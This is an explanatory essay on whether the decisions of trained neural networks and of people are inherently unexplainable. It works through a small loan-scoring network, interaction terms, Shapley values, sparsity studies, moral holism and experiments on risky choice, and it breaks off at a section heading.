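# How far the decisions of trained networks and of people depend on context, and whether that makes them unexplainable

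## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn from examples how to turn an input into an output. Banks, hospitals and employers use them to help make decisions about people, and computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can explain those decisions. Some writers argue that nobody can, even in principle, because each fact that goes into a network matters only in combination with the others. Several of them say the same is true of human decisions.

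Suppose an applicant asks a bank for a loan of 20,000 dollars. She earns 45,000 a year, owes 9,000 on credit cards and started her present job eight months ago. The bank feeds those four numbers into a network, which estimates a 0.41 chance that she will repay. The bank lends only above 0.6, so it turns her down. She then applies to a second bank, where a loan officer reads the same four numbers and also turns her down.

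She asks both banks why. The officer tells her she hasn't been in her job long enough, and the first bank's software prints nearly the same reason, "time in current job". Both answers are short and sound sensible. But neither includes her income, and if she had earned twice as much, her eight months in the job might not have mattered to either bank.

### What a network is

The first bank's network could be very small. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) uses one with four inputs, two layers of 16 units each and a single output. Here the inputs are the applicant's four numbers. Every unit in the first layer receives all four, multiplies each by a number of its own called a weight, adds up the products together with a fixed offset, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero:

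activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the offset. The result is the unit's activation for this applicant. Suppose the bank counts money in tens of thousands and time in years, and one unit has weights of 0.2 for income, −1 for debt, −0.5 for the size of the loan and 1.5 for time in the job, with an offset of 0.6. Its sum for her is 0.9 − 0.9 − 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.6, so its activation is 0.6. The other 15 units in the first layer do the same calculation with different weights. The second layer takes those 16 activations as its inputs. The output unit combines the second layer's 16 activations into one number, and a final function converts that number to a value between 0 and 1. The network has one weight for each connection, so it has 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16, or 336, weights.

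Training sets these weights automatically, starting from random values. The training program runs an old loan through the network, compares the output with what the borrower did, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error. It then shifts each weight a little in the better direction and repeats the process with the next loan. When training stops, the weights stay fixed. The network has no separate entry for "new jobs are risky", only 336 numbers that together give good predictions. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have the same kind of parts but far more of them. Their input is text, and their output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text.

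### Context in three senses

In this dispute, "context" usually means everything a decision depends on other than the one fact under discussion. People use the word in different senses, though, and an argument that is sound for one sense can fail for another.

The *input context* of a fact is everything else the system or person has to go on when deciding. If the fact is the eight months, the network's input context is only the other three numbers. The officer's is those three numbers plus whatever else reached him, perhaps her manner across the desk or the queue at the door.

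The *learned context* is what a decision-maker has retained from the past. For the network, this is in the weights, which were shaped by all the loans in the training data. Different loans would have produced different weights, and the network might then have approved the application. The officer's learned context includes his training, the habits of his branch, and perhaps his memory of a borrower in a new job who stopped paying in the third month.

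The *question context* is who asks for an explanation, for what purpose, and compared with what alternative. It affects which answer is adequate, but not the decision itself. The applicant may want to know why the bank refused her and not a colleague on the same salary. A regulator wants to know whether the bank treats women as it treats men, and the engineer who maintains the network wants to know whether a fault in the data has affected it. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, sort the people who ask into six kinds. They say that engineers want explanations of how the network functions, and that the "data subject", the person affected by the outcome, cares mostly about its ethical side. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, points out that ordinary conversation works in a similar way.

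### Causes, reasons, justifications and explanations

A *cause* of the refusal is anything that helped to bring it about, including the figure for time in the job and the network's weights. If a clerk had typed 80 months instead of 8 and the loan had been approved, the typing error would have been a cause of the approval. Some causes of the officer's decision may be things he would never think of citing, such as a bad night's sleep.

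A *reason* is a consideration on which someone bases a decision. The officer believed that a short time in the job made repayment less certain, and that was his reason. Whether a network has reasons in this sense is a separate philosophical question. It is safest to read "a network's reasons" as meaning the inputs that pushed its output up or down.

A *justification* shows that a decision is acceptable, and it need not have played any part in the decision. If the officer had refused the applicant because he disliked her accent, the eight months would still justify the refusal under the bank's rules, although they neither caused it nor were his reason for it. Conversely, Ras and colleagues note that a person can understand how a network reached an outcome without accepting the outcome as valid.

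An *explanation* is an answer to a "why?" that someone gives to someone else, and it can draw on causes, on reasons or on a justification. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) traces much of the disagreement over networks to differences in which of these people expect. Some researchers accept an explanation that names features of the input and justifies the output by them, and under this narrow definition networks can count as explainable. An "introspective" explanation has to come from the operation that generated the decision, and even methods that look inside the network do not guarantee that. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to take trained networks apart, as uncovering the causal mechanisms underneath. The kind of explanation matters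 in practice because the law requires some assessments to be explainable, as Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, observes. An applicant with a right to an explanation could get a list of causes from one bank and a justification from another.

### What an account would have to be like

A *compact account* is a description of how decisions come about that is far shorter than the network and that a person can follow. Shortness alone is not enough, because the 336 weights would fit on a sheet of paper but the applicant would learn nothing from reading them. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) treats shortness as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation that people can interpret, so a proof that no short explanation exists would also rule out an interpretable one.

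An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what produced the decision. If "time in current job" came from a separate program that writes plausible sentences about refused loans and has no access to the network, it might persuade everyone and still be unfaithful. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) introduces the word "exoplanations" for statements that look like explanations of an output but do not reflect the mechanism behind it. Technical papers often apply a weaker test, which Ras and colleagues call fidelity. It measures how closely the explanation's mapping from inputs to outputs matches the network's. An explanation can pass this test without being faithful, because two different calculations can give the same results, as when one clerk multiplies by repeated addition and another looks the answer up in a table.

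The scope of an account also matters. A *whole-network account* explains what the network does on all inputs, which here means every applicant the bank might see. A *single-decision account* explains one output for one input, such as this woman's refusal. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) calls these "global" and "local" explanations. The applicant has asked only for a single-decision account, but a regulator might need a whole-network account.

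Last, a decision that nobody has explained yet is not necessarily *inherently unexplainable*, meaning impossible to explain even in principle. The two are easy to confuse in the small network. Each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so the wiring does not show where one working part ends and another begins. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* counts 2³³⁶ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹) candidate sets of connections that an exhaustive search for meaningful parts would have to check, which is too many for any computer. Meaningful parts may still exist, and a better method might find them without checking every set. Calling the network inherently unexplainable means claiming that no compact and faithful account of it exists. Many of those who work on the problem assume otherwise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats the gaps as work still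 to do.

### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the case for inherent unexplainability looks like this.

1. What one input contributes to a decision depends on the other inputs and on the learned weights.
2. The same holds of people: what one fact contributes to a person's decision depends on the rest of the situation and on that person's past.
3. No account much shorter than the network is faithful, whether it is an account of the whole network or of one decision.
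4. The context of a decision cannot be fully stated.
5. An explanation must be both short and complete, where "complete" means that it leaves out nothing on which the decision depended.

Therefore the decisions of trained networks, and of people, are inherently unexplainable.

Premise 1 matters because, if it were false, each fact would have a fixed effect on the decision. Some lenders use scorecards that work this way, adding or subtracting a set number of points for each fact whatever the other facts are. With four facts, the applicant could see how many points she gained or lost for each, and those four numbers would fully explain the decision. No such list of points exists when the effect of eight months in a job varies with income, debt and the size of the loan.

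The argument can then reach its conclusion in two separate ways. First, if every faithful account is nearly as long as the network, then a short account must leave out something that mattered, and nothing can satisfy the demand in premise 5. Second, if there is always more context to state, then no account is complete, however long it is. A person can accept either and reject the other. For example, the four inputs and 336 weights appear to be a full list of what the small network's output depends on, and someone could grant that but deny that the list has a short version. Premise 2 then extends the argument to the loan officer and to everyone else who has explained their actions to another person.

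### Who has held it

Turing (1950), the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test for machine thinking, contains a precursor of the argument. Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment.

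The same paper contains a forerunner of premise 4. Turing considered the objection that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance. For example, a driver has rules for a red light and a green one, but may have none for a fault that shows both at once. Turing agreed that complete "rules of conduct" seem impossible, but denied that this implies there are no complete "laws of behaviour". Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, so they belong with reasons. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a body, so they belong with causes. To show how little one can conclude from failing to find such laws, he described a program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to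 learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. The program was itself a short, exact account of what the machine did, but that account was hard to work out from the replies alone.

Later writers made stronger claims. *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand* (Clark, 2017) quotes the technology writer David Weinberger, who called the justification that computers supply "alien" to the human kind. He therefore disagrees with premise 2. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Machine Learning Widens the Gap Between Knowledge and Understanding* (2019), by the time of his book *Everyday Chaos* he thought people must stop insisting on always understanding how things happen.

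Most of the others put people and machines in the same position. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of very advanced systems have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suspect that networks trained on complicated tasks, and brains, may have no compact description. Sarkar expects explanations to lose more detail as models grow. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), doubt that anyone could summarize a model that takes up terabytes in a paragraph. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, comes closest to the whole argument. Cheng defines a full explanation as a set of readable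 rules that covers every input.

Two papers offer proofs, but neither proof covers people. Rao's theorem is that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on some inputs. Suzuki and Wang claim that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation, and complete faithfulness to the system's behaviour as a whole. Their recommendation is milder than the conclusion above. They say designers should give up complete faithfulness and explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

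## How the effect of one input comes to depend on the others

Premise 1 is a claim about arithmetic, and a network with only three inputs is enough to test it. Suppose each input is 0 or 1. The first, x₁, is 1 if a loan applicant has debts, x₂ is 1 if she has a high income, and x₃ is 1 if she is self-employed. The network turns these into a score, and a higher score makes a loan more likely:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

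h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

score = 2·ReLU(h₁ − x₃) − 3·h₂

The max(0, z) function in the first bank's network is usually called ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit". Unit h₁ is active only if the applicant has both debts and a high income, and h₂ only if she has debts without a high income. Self-employment cancels the effect of h₁. A bank might end up with such a network if its well-paid, salaried borrowers with earlier debts had been unusually good at repaying.

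Take an applicant with debts, a high income and a salaried job. For her, h₁ = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and h₂ = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, so her score is 2·ReLU(1 − 0) − 0 = 2. Without the debts, both units would be at 0 and so would her score. Debt therefore adds 2 points in her case. The same calculation for everyone else gives this table:

| Income | Work | Score without debts | Score with debts | Effect of debt |
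|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Salaried | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| High | Self-employed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not high | Salaried | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Not high | Self-employed | 0 | −3 | −3 |

Two weights in the network multiply x₁, one in h₁ and one in h₂, and both equal 1. Neither weight alone gives the effect of debt, because x₂ and x₃ determine whether the signal is passed on. AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, compare ReLU units to the yes-or-no branches of a decision tree, since each one either passes a feature on or suppresses it. Without the ReLUs, the three formulas would reduce to a single sum, −x₁ + 5x₂ − 2x₃ − 2, and debt would lower every applicant's score by exactly one point, as on a scorecard.

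The effect of debt also depends on the later weights. If training had set the last weight to 0 instead of −3, debt would never have counted against anyone. So premise 1 holds for this network, for both the input context and the learned context.

### Interactions

Because the inputs are 0 or 1, a product such as x₁x₂ equals 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. That makes it possible to write the whole network without any ReLUs:

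score = −3x₁ + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃

Debt by itself costs 3 points. Debt together with a high income brings 5 points that neither brings alone, and adding self-employment to those two takes 2 points away. The second and third terms are *interactions*: parts of the output that are due to several inputs together and not to any of them alone. To find the size of the first interaction directly, take the score with both debt and high income (2), subtract the score with only debt (−3) and the score with only high income (0), and add back the score with neither (0). The result is 5. For larger groups of inputs the recipe is the same, with alternating signs:

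I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here S is the group, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(T) is the network's output when only the inputs in T are present. The formula comes from the economist John Harsanyi's work on bargaining. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) applies it to networks and shows that all these terms, plus the output with nothing present, add up to exactly the network's output.

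Three inputs allow eight terms: a constant, three for single inputs, three for pairs and one for all three together. The loan network uses three of the eight. With n inputs there can be 2ⁿ terms, or 1,024 for ten inputs and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) notes that this exponential growth rules out checking every term.

Most real inputs are words or image patches rather than zeros and ones, so researchers convert them by "masking". They take one input, replace some of its parts with a blank, and record each part as 1 if it is still there and 0 if it is not. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Blanking out "never" changes the network's classification from positive to negative. Methods that give each word a single number assign positive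 sentiment to both "never" and "fails", although the two words express praise only as a pair.

### What a single number for debt hides

Many explanation tools nevertheless produce one number per input, and the best-known such number is the *Shapley value*. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it for dividing a team's winnings among its members. For a network, the calculation starts from a baseline, such as an applicant with all inputs at 0, then switches on the real applicant's inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. This is repeated for every possible order, and an input's Shapley value is the average of the changes it made.

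For the salaried applicant with debts and a high income, x₃ stays 0, so only the order of the other two inputs matters. If debt is added first, it changes the score from 0 to −3, and income then raises it from −3 to 2. If income is added first, it changes nothing, and debt then raises the score from 0 to 2. Averaging over the two orders gives a Shapley value of (−3 + 2)/2 = −0.5 for debt and (5 + 0)/2 = +2.5 for income. These add up to her score of 2, as Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. The formula with interactions gives the same answer, because Shapley values divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved. Debt's value is therefore its own −3 plus half of the 5.

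On this account, debt counted slightly against her, but paying off her debts would lower her score by 2. The −0.5 is an average of debt's effect on her score and the effect it would have if her income were not high. Debt doesn't change any applicant's score by that amount. The two Shapley values also don't determine which network produced them. A plain scorecard with −0.5 points for debt and 2.5 for high income would give her the same score and the same Shapley values, but under that scorecard, paying off the debt would raise her score.

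The sign of a Shapley value can also depend on the baseline, which is part of the question context. If the baseline is an applicant with a high income, a salaried job and no debts, the only difference is the debt, and its Shapley value is +2. The calculation is correct, but someone who reads −0.5 as advice about what to change will draw the opposite of the right conclusion. Tools of this kind, called attribution methods, have other limits that matter for explaining single decisions.

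### Attention and shared units

Language models have further sources of interaction. Each word starts as the same list of numbers wherever it appears, apart from information about its position. An operation called *attention* then updates each word's numbers using information from other words. The network computes how well each word matches the words before it, converts the results into shares that add up to 1, and adds a mixture of the other words' numbers in those proportions.

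A toy example with two numbers per word shows what attention does. The first number relates to money and the second to water, and "bank" starts as (1, 1), "loan" as (4, 0) and "river" as (0, 4). If, in "the loan came from the bank", half of the attention from "bank" goes to "loan" and the rest to words whose numbers are all zero, "bank" becomes (1, 1) + 0.5 × (4, 0) = (3, 1). In "the river burst its bank", the same step gives (1, 3). A unit in the next layer that picks up the first number will react three times as strongly to "bank" in the first sentence as in the second. The shares of attention also depend on the words, because the network calculates them by multiplying one word's numbers with another's. Attention therefore produces products like x₁x₂ without needing a ReLU.

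The parts that carry out this operation, called attention heads, also depend on one another. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) switched off random sets of heads in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, working on three layers (96 heads) at a time, and measured how well it answered multiple-choice questions on American history. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, explained much more of the change in accuracy in the late layers than in the early ones. How much this matters depends on the purpose. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the heads that a similar model needs for arithmetic problems and ignored interactions. It did about as well as ProxySPEX, although ProxySPEX was run with only a tenth of the method's original budget and could search only three layers.

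Individual units are also hard to interpret because a network often needs more features than it has units, so several features share a unit. This is called *superposition*. Suppose two units carry three features: debt as (1, 0), travel as (0, 1) and music as (1, 1). If the first unit is active, the text could be about debt or music, and the second unit is needed to tell which. This works as long as debt and travel rarely occur together, because together they would produce the same activations as music. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, see this sharing as the obstacle to interpreting a network completely, unit by unit. They propose giving each unit a profile of how strongly it counts for or against many propositions, instead of a single meaning.

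Even after researchers break a network's activations down into features, what one feature stands for can depend on which others are active. *PolySAE* (2026) starts from a sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding such features, and adds terms for products of features. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the product of a "coffee" feature and a "star" feature picked out passages about Starbucks, which neither feature would have done by itself.

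The effect of one training example can also depend on the others. Butler and colleagues analysed 300,000 image classifiers, each trained on a different half of the same 50,000 pictures, to see which training pictures affected how a new one was classified. Some pictures together had more influence than the sum of their separate influences, while others, which were near-duplicates, had less. A training example therefore has no fixed contribution.

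### How many interactions matter

2ⁿ is only an upper limit. The main objection to drawing large conclusions from premise 1 is that trained networks use very few of the possible interactions in practice. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has argued this for several years. Ren and colleagues in the group tested three language models, with between 1.3 and 7 billion weights, on 1,000 sentences. They chose ten words from each sentence and computed all 1,024 terms. On average, only about 30 to 50 terms were larger than a twentieth of the largest one, although the number varied considerably between sentences.

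They also offer a proof that explains why. An interaction among ten words disappears when any one of them is hidden, so a network that relied on many such interactions would break down whenever someone covered a word. Most useful networks cope with partly hidden inputs. The proof therefore assumes that there are no interactions among very many words, that confidence rises on average as more of the input becomes visible, and that it doesn't drop too steeply when parts are hidden. Under these conditions, the number of sizeable interactions stays far below 2ⁿ, as long as positive and negative interactions don't almost entirely cancel out. The condition that confidence rises on average held for 85 to 90 percent of the sentences. The proof doesn't cover the rest, but they also had fairly few sizeable interactions, between 43 and 80 on average.

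In the group's latest study, *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) tested image classifiers, language models with up to 14 billion weights, and a network that recognises three-dimensional shapes. They added "or" terms, which apply if at least one of several parts is visible, to the "and" terms used so far. With ten parts per input there were 2,048 possible terms, of which between 10 and 79 were sizeable on average, depending on the model. The 100 largest terms reproduced the outputs on all masked versions with an R² of 0.997. (R² is 1 if an approximation captures all the variation in the output and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average.) The many small terms therefore add up to little. Two other papers from 2026 report similar sparsity. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*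 typically finds no more than about 50 sizeable terms per input, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* finds that most terms are close to zero in its sample of 20 texts.

Ten parts are few compared with the hundreds of words in real documents, so Kang and colleagues borrowed a technique from error-correcting codes that finds the large terms without listing every possible one. They tested it on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small language model, and on two sets of reading questions with a Llama model of 3 billion weights. The table compares their approximation with the better of two standard methods that give each word or sentence one number and allow no interactions.

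| Task and length of input | Average number of terms kept | R² with interactions | R² without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions on a paragraph, 256–511 words | 57 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Questions on several articles, 8–15 sentences | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
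| Questions on several articles, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The last two columns support premise 1 in real language models. If every word or sentence had a fixed effect, the methods without interactions would have captured all of the variation, but on the short multi-article questions they captured little more than a third of it. Shapley values did worse, with an R² of −17 on the longest reviews. Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values only have to add up to the output for the complete input, not predict the output when parts are missing. They also predict poorly for the loan network. Using its Shapley values of −0.5 and +2.5 to predict the four scores the applicant could get with and without her debts and her income gives an R² of 0.02.

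ProxySPEX matches the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many runs of the model. It relies on a pattern among the large interaction terms. If three words interact strongly, the pairs among them usually do too. In a test on film reviews and image captions, the pattern predicted which terms with one fewer input would be large, and more than 80 percent of them were. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of a much larger set.

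### What the small counts leave out

The table also weakens the objection, because accuracy falls along with the number of terms as the reviews get longer. For a review of over a thousand words, 82 terms leave 29 percent of the variation unexplained. This may be partly because Kang and colleagues limited the search to interactions among roughly five words at most. They say the method can fail where the underlying interactions aren't sparse. The unexplained variation might come from a few larger interactions or from a great many small ones, and the R² doesn't show which.

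Another limitation is that R² measures how well the approximation predicts the network's responses to badly damaged reviews, whereas someone may want its verdict on the intact review explained. Each random mask hides each word with a probability of one half, so nearly all masks remove between 450 and 550 words from a 1,000-word review. A term that matters only when almost all the text is present would barely affect R², yet it could decide the verdict on the intact review.

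The studies with ten parts come much closer to a perfect fit, but the researchers choose the parts. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer of the network into 25 blocks, kept the ten with the highest average activation, and left the other 15 visible throughout. Any interaction between a chosen block and one of those 15 is therefore counted as part of the chosen block's own effect. The procedure also looks for the set of terms with the smallest total size, which favors sparse results. The terms must still match the output on every masked version to within a small tolerance, which limits how much sparsity the search can create. But because there are 2,048 adjustable terms for 1,024 outputs, other sets of terms would fit equally well. Zhang and colleagues accept that theirs is one possible representation and not fully equivalent to the function the network computes.

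The number of terms needed also depends on the kind of term. The Shanghai group counts "and" and "or" terms. SPEX and ProxySPEX count parity terms, which add their amount if an even number of their inputs is present and subtract it if the number is odd. The loan network needs three "and" terms but all eight parity terms. If the baseline applicant had debts, it would need five "and" terms and a constant. So 50 terms in one study and 200 in another are not measurements of the same quantity, and neither is simply the number of interactions in the network.

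In an earlier paper from the Shanghai group, *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) called the idea that networks encode such concepts "too counter-intuitive" and said that the existing support was insufficient. They looked for more evidence by checking, among other things, whether the same interactions recur across inputs. Later results are fairly strong evidence that they do. For a network that detects glasses in photographs of faces, Zhang and colleagues found that a list of 100 interactions covered 83 percent of the sizeable ones in an average photograph. One would expect much less overlap if the interactions were only an artefact of the fitting procedure.

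Sparsity is not guaranteed for every task, however. Ren and colleagues list exceptions, and the clearest is a network that judges whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Changing any digit reverses the right answer, whatever the other digits are, so the "and" terms are not sparse at all. A single parity term would be enough, so sparsity again depends on the choice of terms. Ren and colleagues consider such tasks untypical, and they are probably right when it comes to recognising faces or judging reviews.

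So the number of possible interactions, 2ⁿ, is poor evidence that a network has no compact account. But a person must also be able to follow the account, and even a short list of interactions may be too hard to follow. Butler and colleagues concede that interactions are harder to read than one number per word. Someone who asked why a film review was classified as positive would get about 200 terms, many of them for groups of words, and would have to work out which terms cancel each other out.

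## Whether human decisions depend on context in the same way

The loan officer counted eight months in a job against the applicant. Suppose the next applicant has also been in her job for eight months, but she left a failing company for it, and half her former colleagues are now out of work. The officer might well count those eight months in her favour. Premise 2 is that human decisions in general depend on context in this way.

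The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a similar view about reasons, which he calls *holism*. He defines it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* as the doctrine that a fact which supports an action or belief in one case can be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. Normally, something's looking red is a reason to believe it is red. For someone who has just taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy stresses that the appearance is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, not even an outweighed one. Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against doing it, but it can count in favour for a protester who thinks the law should not interfere in private life.

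Holists have names for the ways context affects reasons. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) illustrates them with a funny remark. A receptive audience is an "enabler", because without it the humour would be no reason to make the remark. Offensiveness is a "defeater", and a gloomy mood that needs breaking is an "intensifier". In the small loan network, a high income acts like an enabler by making debt count in an applicant's favour, and self-employment acts like a defeater by cancelling that effect.

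Some philosophers reject holism by including more facts in the reason. On their view, the protester's whole reason was "it is illegal and the law is a bad one", and this reason always counts the same way. The loan network's formula, −3x₁ + 5x₁x₂ − 2x₁x₂x₃, shows how little this description differs from the holist one. Each combination of facts has a fixed number, as these philosophers would like, yet the effect of debt still ranges from −3 to +2, as Dancy would expect. The more facts a reason includes, however, the less often the same reason recurs, and the harder it is to believe that people act on it.

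John McDowell, whose work inspired many of the holists, thinks that a good person knows what to do "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person", and that no set of principles fully captures this knowledge. Cullity points out in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* that this view is logically independent of holism. The loan network shows that holism can hold without it, since the effect of debt varies but the whole policy fits on one line.

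### Why a learner needs a pattern

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply to Dancy and other particularists. They accept that a moral verdict can reverse repeatedly as someone learns more facts. Someone might judge an act wrong on hearing that it broke a promise, then right on hearing that it saved a life, then wrong again on hearing that it cost many more lives. But the three philosophers argue that such verdicts must follow some pattern.

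Tsu (2012) sets out their argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People have finite minds and learn a word such as "game" or "wrong" from a limited number of examples. They can then apply it correctly to new cases, so they can't simply have memorised the answers. The best explanation is that the learners picked up something the examples have in common. This may be only a list of alternatives, such as "has feature A, or B, or C".

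Tsu isn't convinced, and gives four objections. If the common element is very complex, it is unclear how anyone could learn it, and if it is simple, someone should have stated it by now. Experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch suggest that people learn typical examples instead of a feature that all examples share, since they recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. People may also learn defaults with exceptions, such as "birds fly". Finally, McDowell thinks that what unites the cases may lie in the people who judge them. Tsu's example is a grown man in a colourful costume who dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer sees this as filial piety, but a foreigner could watch several such dances, notice what they have in common, and still not see why the word applies.

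These objections work against the idea of a single shared property, but less well against the idea of a looser pattern. A program could store typical birds and measure how closely a new animal resembles them, or it could store a default and its exceptions. Either way, it would follow a finite procedure that someone could write down. Each child also has to learn even the outlook that McDowell describes through a finite upbringing.

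A trained network learns from a finite set of cases, and its weights hold whatever it carries over to new ones. The weights and wiring together specify its pattern exactly, so no trained network is uncodifiable in the strict sense. The pattern may still be too long for people to use. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are limited enough for people to reason with it consciously. He suspects that a principle as long as one encyclopaedia volume would be too long, and estimates that 200 million lines of code would fill about 1,000 volumes. At that rate, with one weight per line, a language model with 7 billion weights would fill 35,000 volumes.

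Dancy suggested that neural networks could help explain how people classify situations without principles. Guarini trained small networks on moral cases and used them to question this. The same doubt applies to both sides, because a network that sorts cases correctly might be using a short standard or a very long one. Some indirect evidence suggests that people use a short one. A child doesn't need millions of examples to learn what a game is, which would be surprising if the pattern were vast. But the child may already have most of the pattern, from evolution or from the rest of life.

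### Choices between gambles

Holism is a view about what *ought* to count as a reason. Even if it is true, people could decide badly by using a fixed scorecard, so premise 2 needs evidence of how people actually decide. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) reports what was then the largest experiment on risky choices. It covered 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. A gamble might be an even chance of winning 20 dollars or losing 5. Participants chose one gamble from each pair, and the researchers then paid them according to one randomly selected choice.

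Peterson and colleagues then trained a series of networks to predict the choices, each with a different restriction built in. The strictest followed expected utility theory, the classic account in economics, which gives every gamble a value of its own:

V(A) = Σ u(xᵢ) · pᵢ

The x's are the possible payoffs of gamble A, the p's are their probabilities, and u converts money into what it is worth to the person. The network could learn any function u, but it had to compute the value of A from A's payoffs and probabilities alone. A version based on prospect theory could also distort the probabilities, because people often treat small chances as larger than they are. The least restricted network received both gambles at once, so the value of A could depend on B. The table shows how often each model favoured the gamble that most participants chose.

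| Model | Can the value of one gamble depend on the other? | Majority choice predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | No | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | No | 82.33% |
| Unrestricted network | Yes | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | Yes | 84.15% |

People's valuations shift with the alternative. Peterson and colleagues call the effect substantial, but it looks modest in the table, where a model with one fixed value per gamble predicts four out of five majority choices. Most of the context effect came from payoffs. Predictions improved only slightly when a payoff's value could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but markedly when it could depend on the payoffs in both gambles. For example, a loss of 5 dollars may feel different when the other gamble risks a loss of 50.

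The unrestricted network predicted well but gave little insight into why people chose as they did, so Peterson and colleagues built a simpler model to match it. The model blends two functions for the value of money, one of which gives losses extra weight, and two for probabilities, one of which exaggerates small chances. The blend depends on both gambles. If one gamble is worse in every respect, the model doesn't use the blend and instead assigns a fixed probability that people will choose the worse gamble. Much of the context dependence can therefore be described in readable terms, but the description is incomplete because two further neural networks set the blend.

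Some of the measured context effect may be carelessness. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) looked at pairs in which one gamble was clearly inferior and found that the choices in this dataset were consistently closer to fifty-fifty than expected. They attribute this to noise in the participants' decisions, and a model with added noise supported that explanation. The unrestricted network's largest improvements on the classic theory included such pairs, so the criticism applies to an important part of the result. But noise doesn't explain the whole result. When Peterson and colleagues removed parts of their simpler model in turn, the most important context effect was the switch between the two functions for money, which is separate from how the model handles clearly inferior gambles.

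Context also affects how people reason about one another. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. Again, a trained network predicted people's moves better than the leading theories did. Based on a more readable version of the network, people's ability to find the best move and to anticipate the other player's appeared to vary with the complexity of the game. A theory that assigns each player a fixed level of skill would not account for this variation.

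### Formulas that beat the experts

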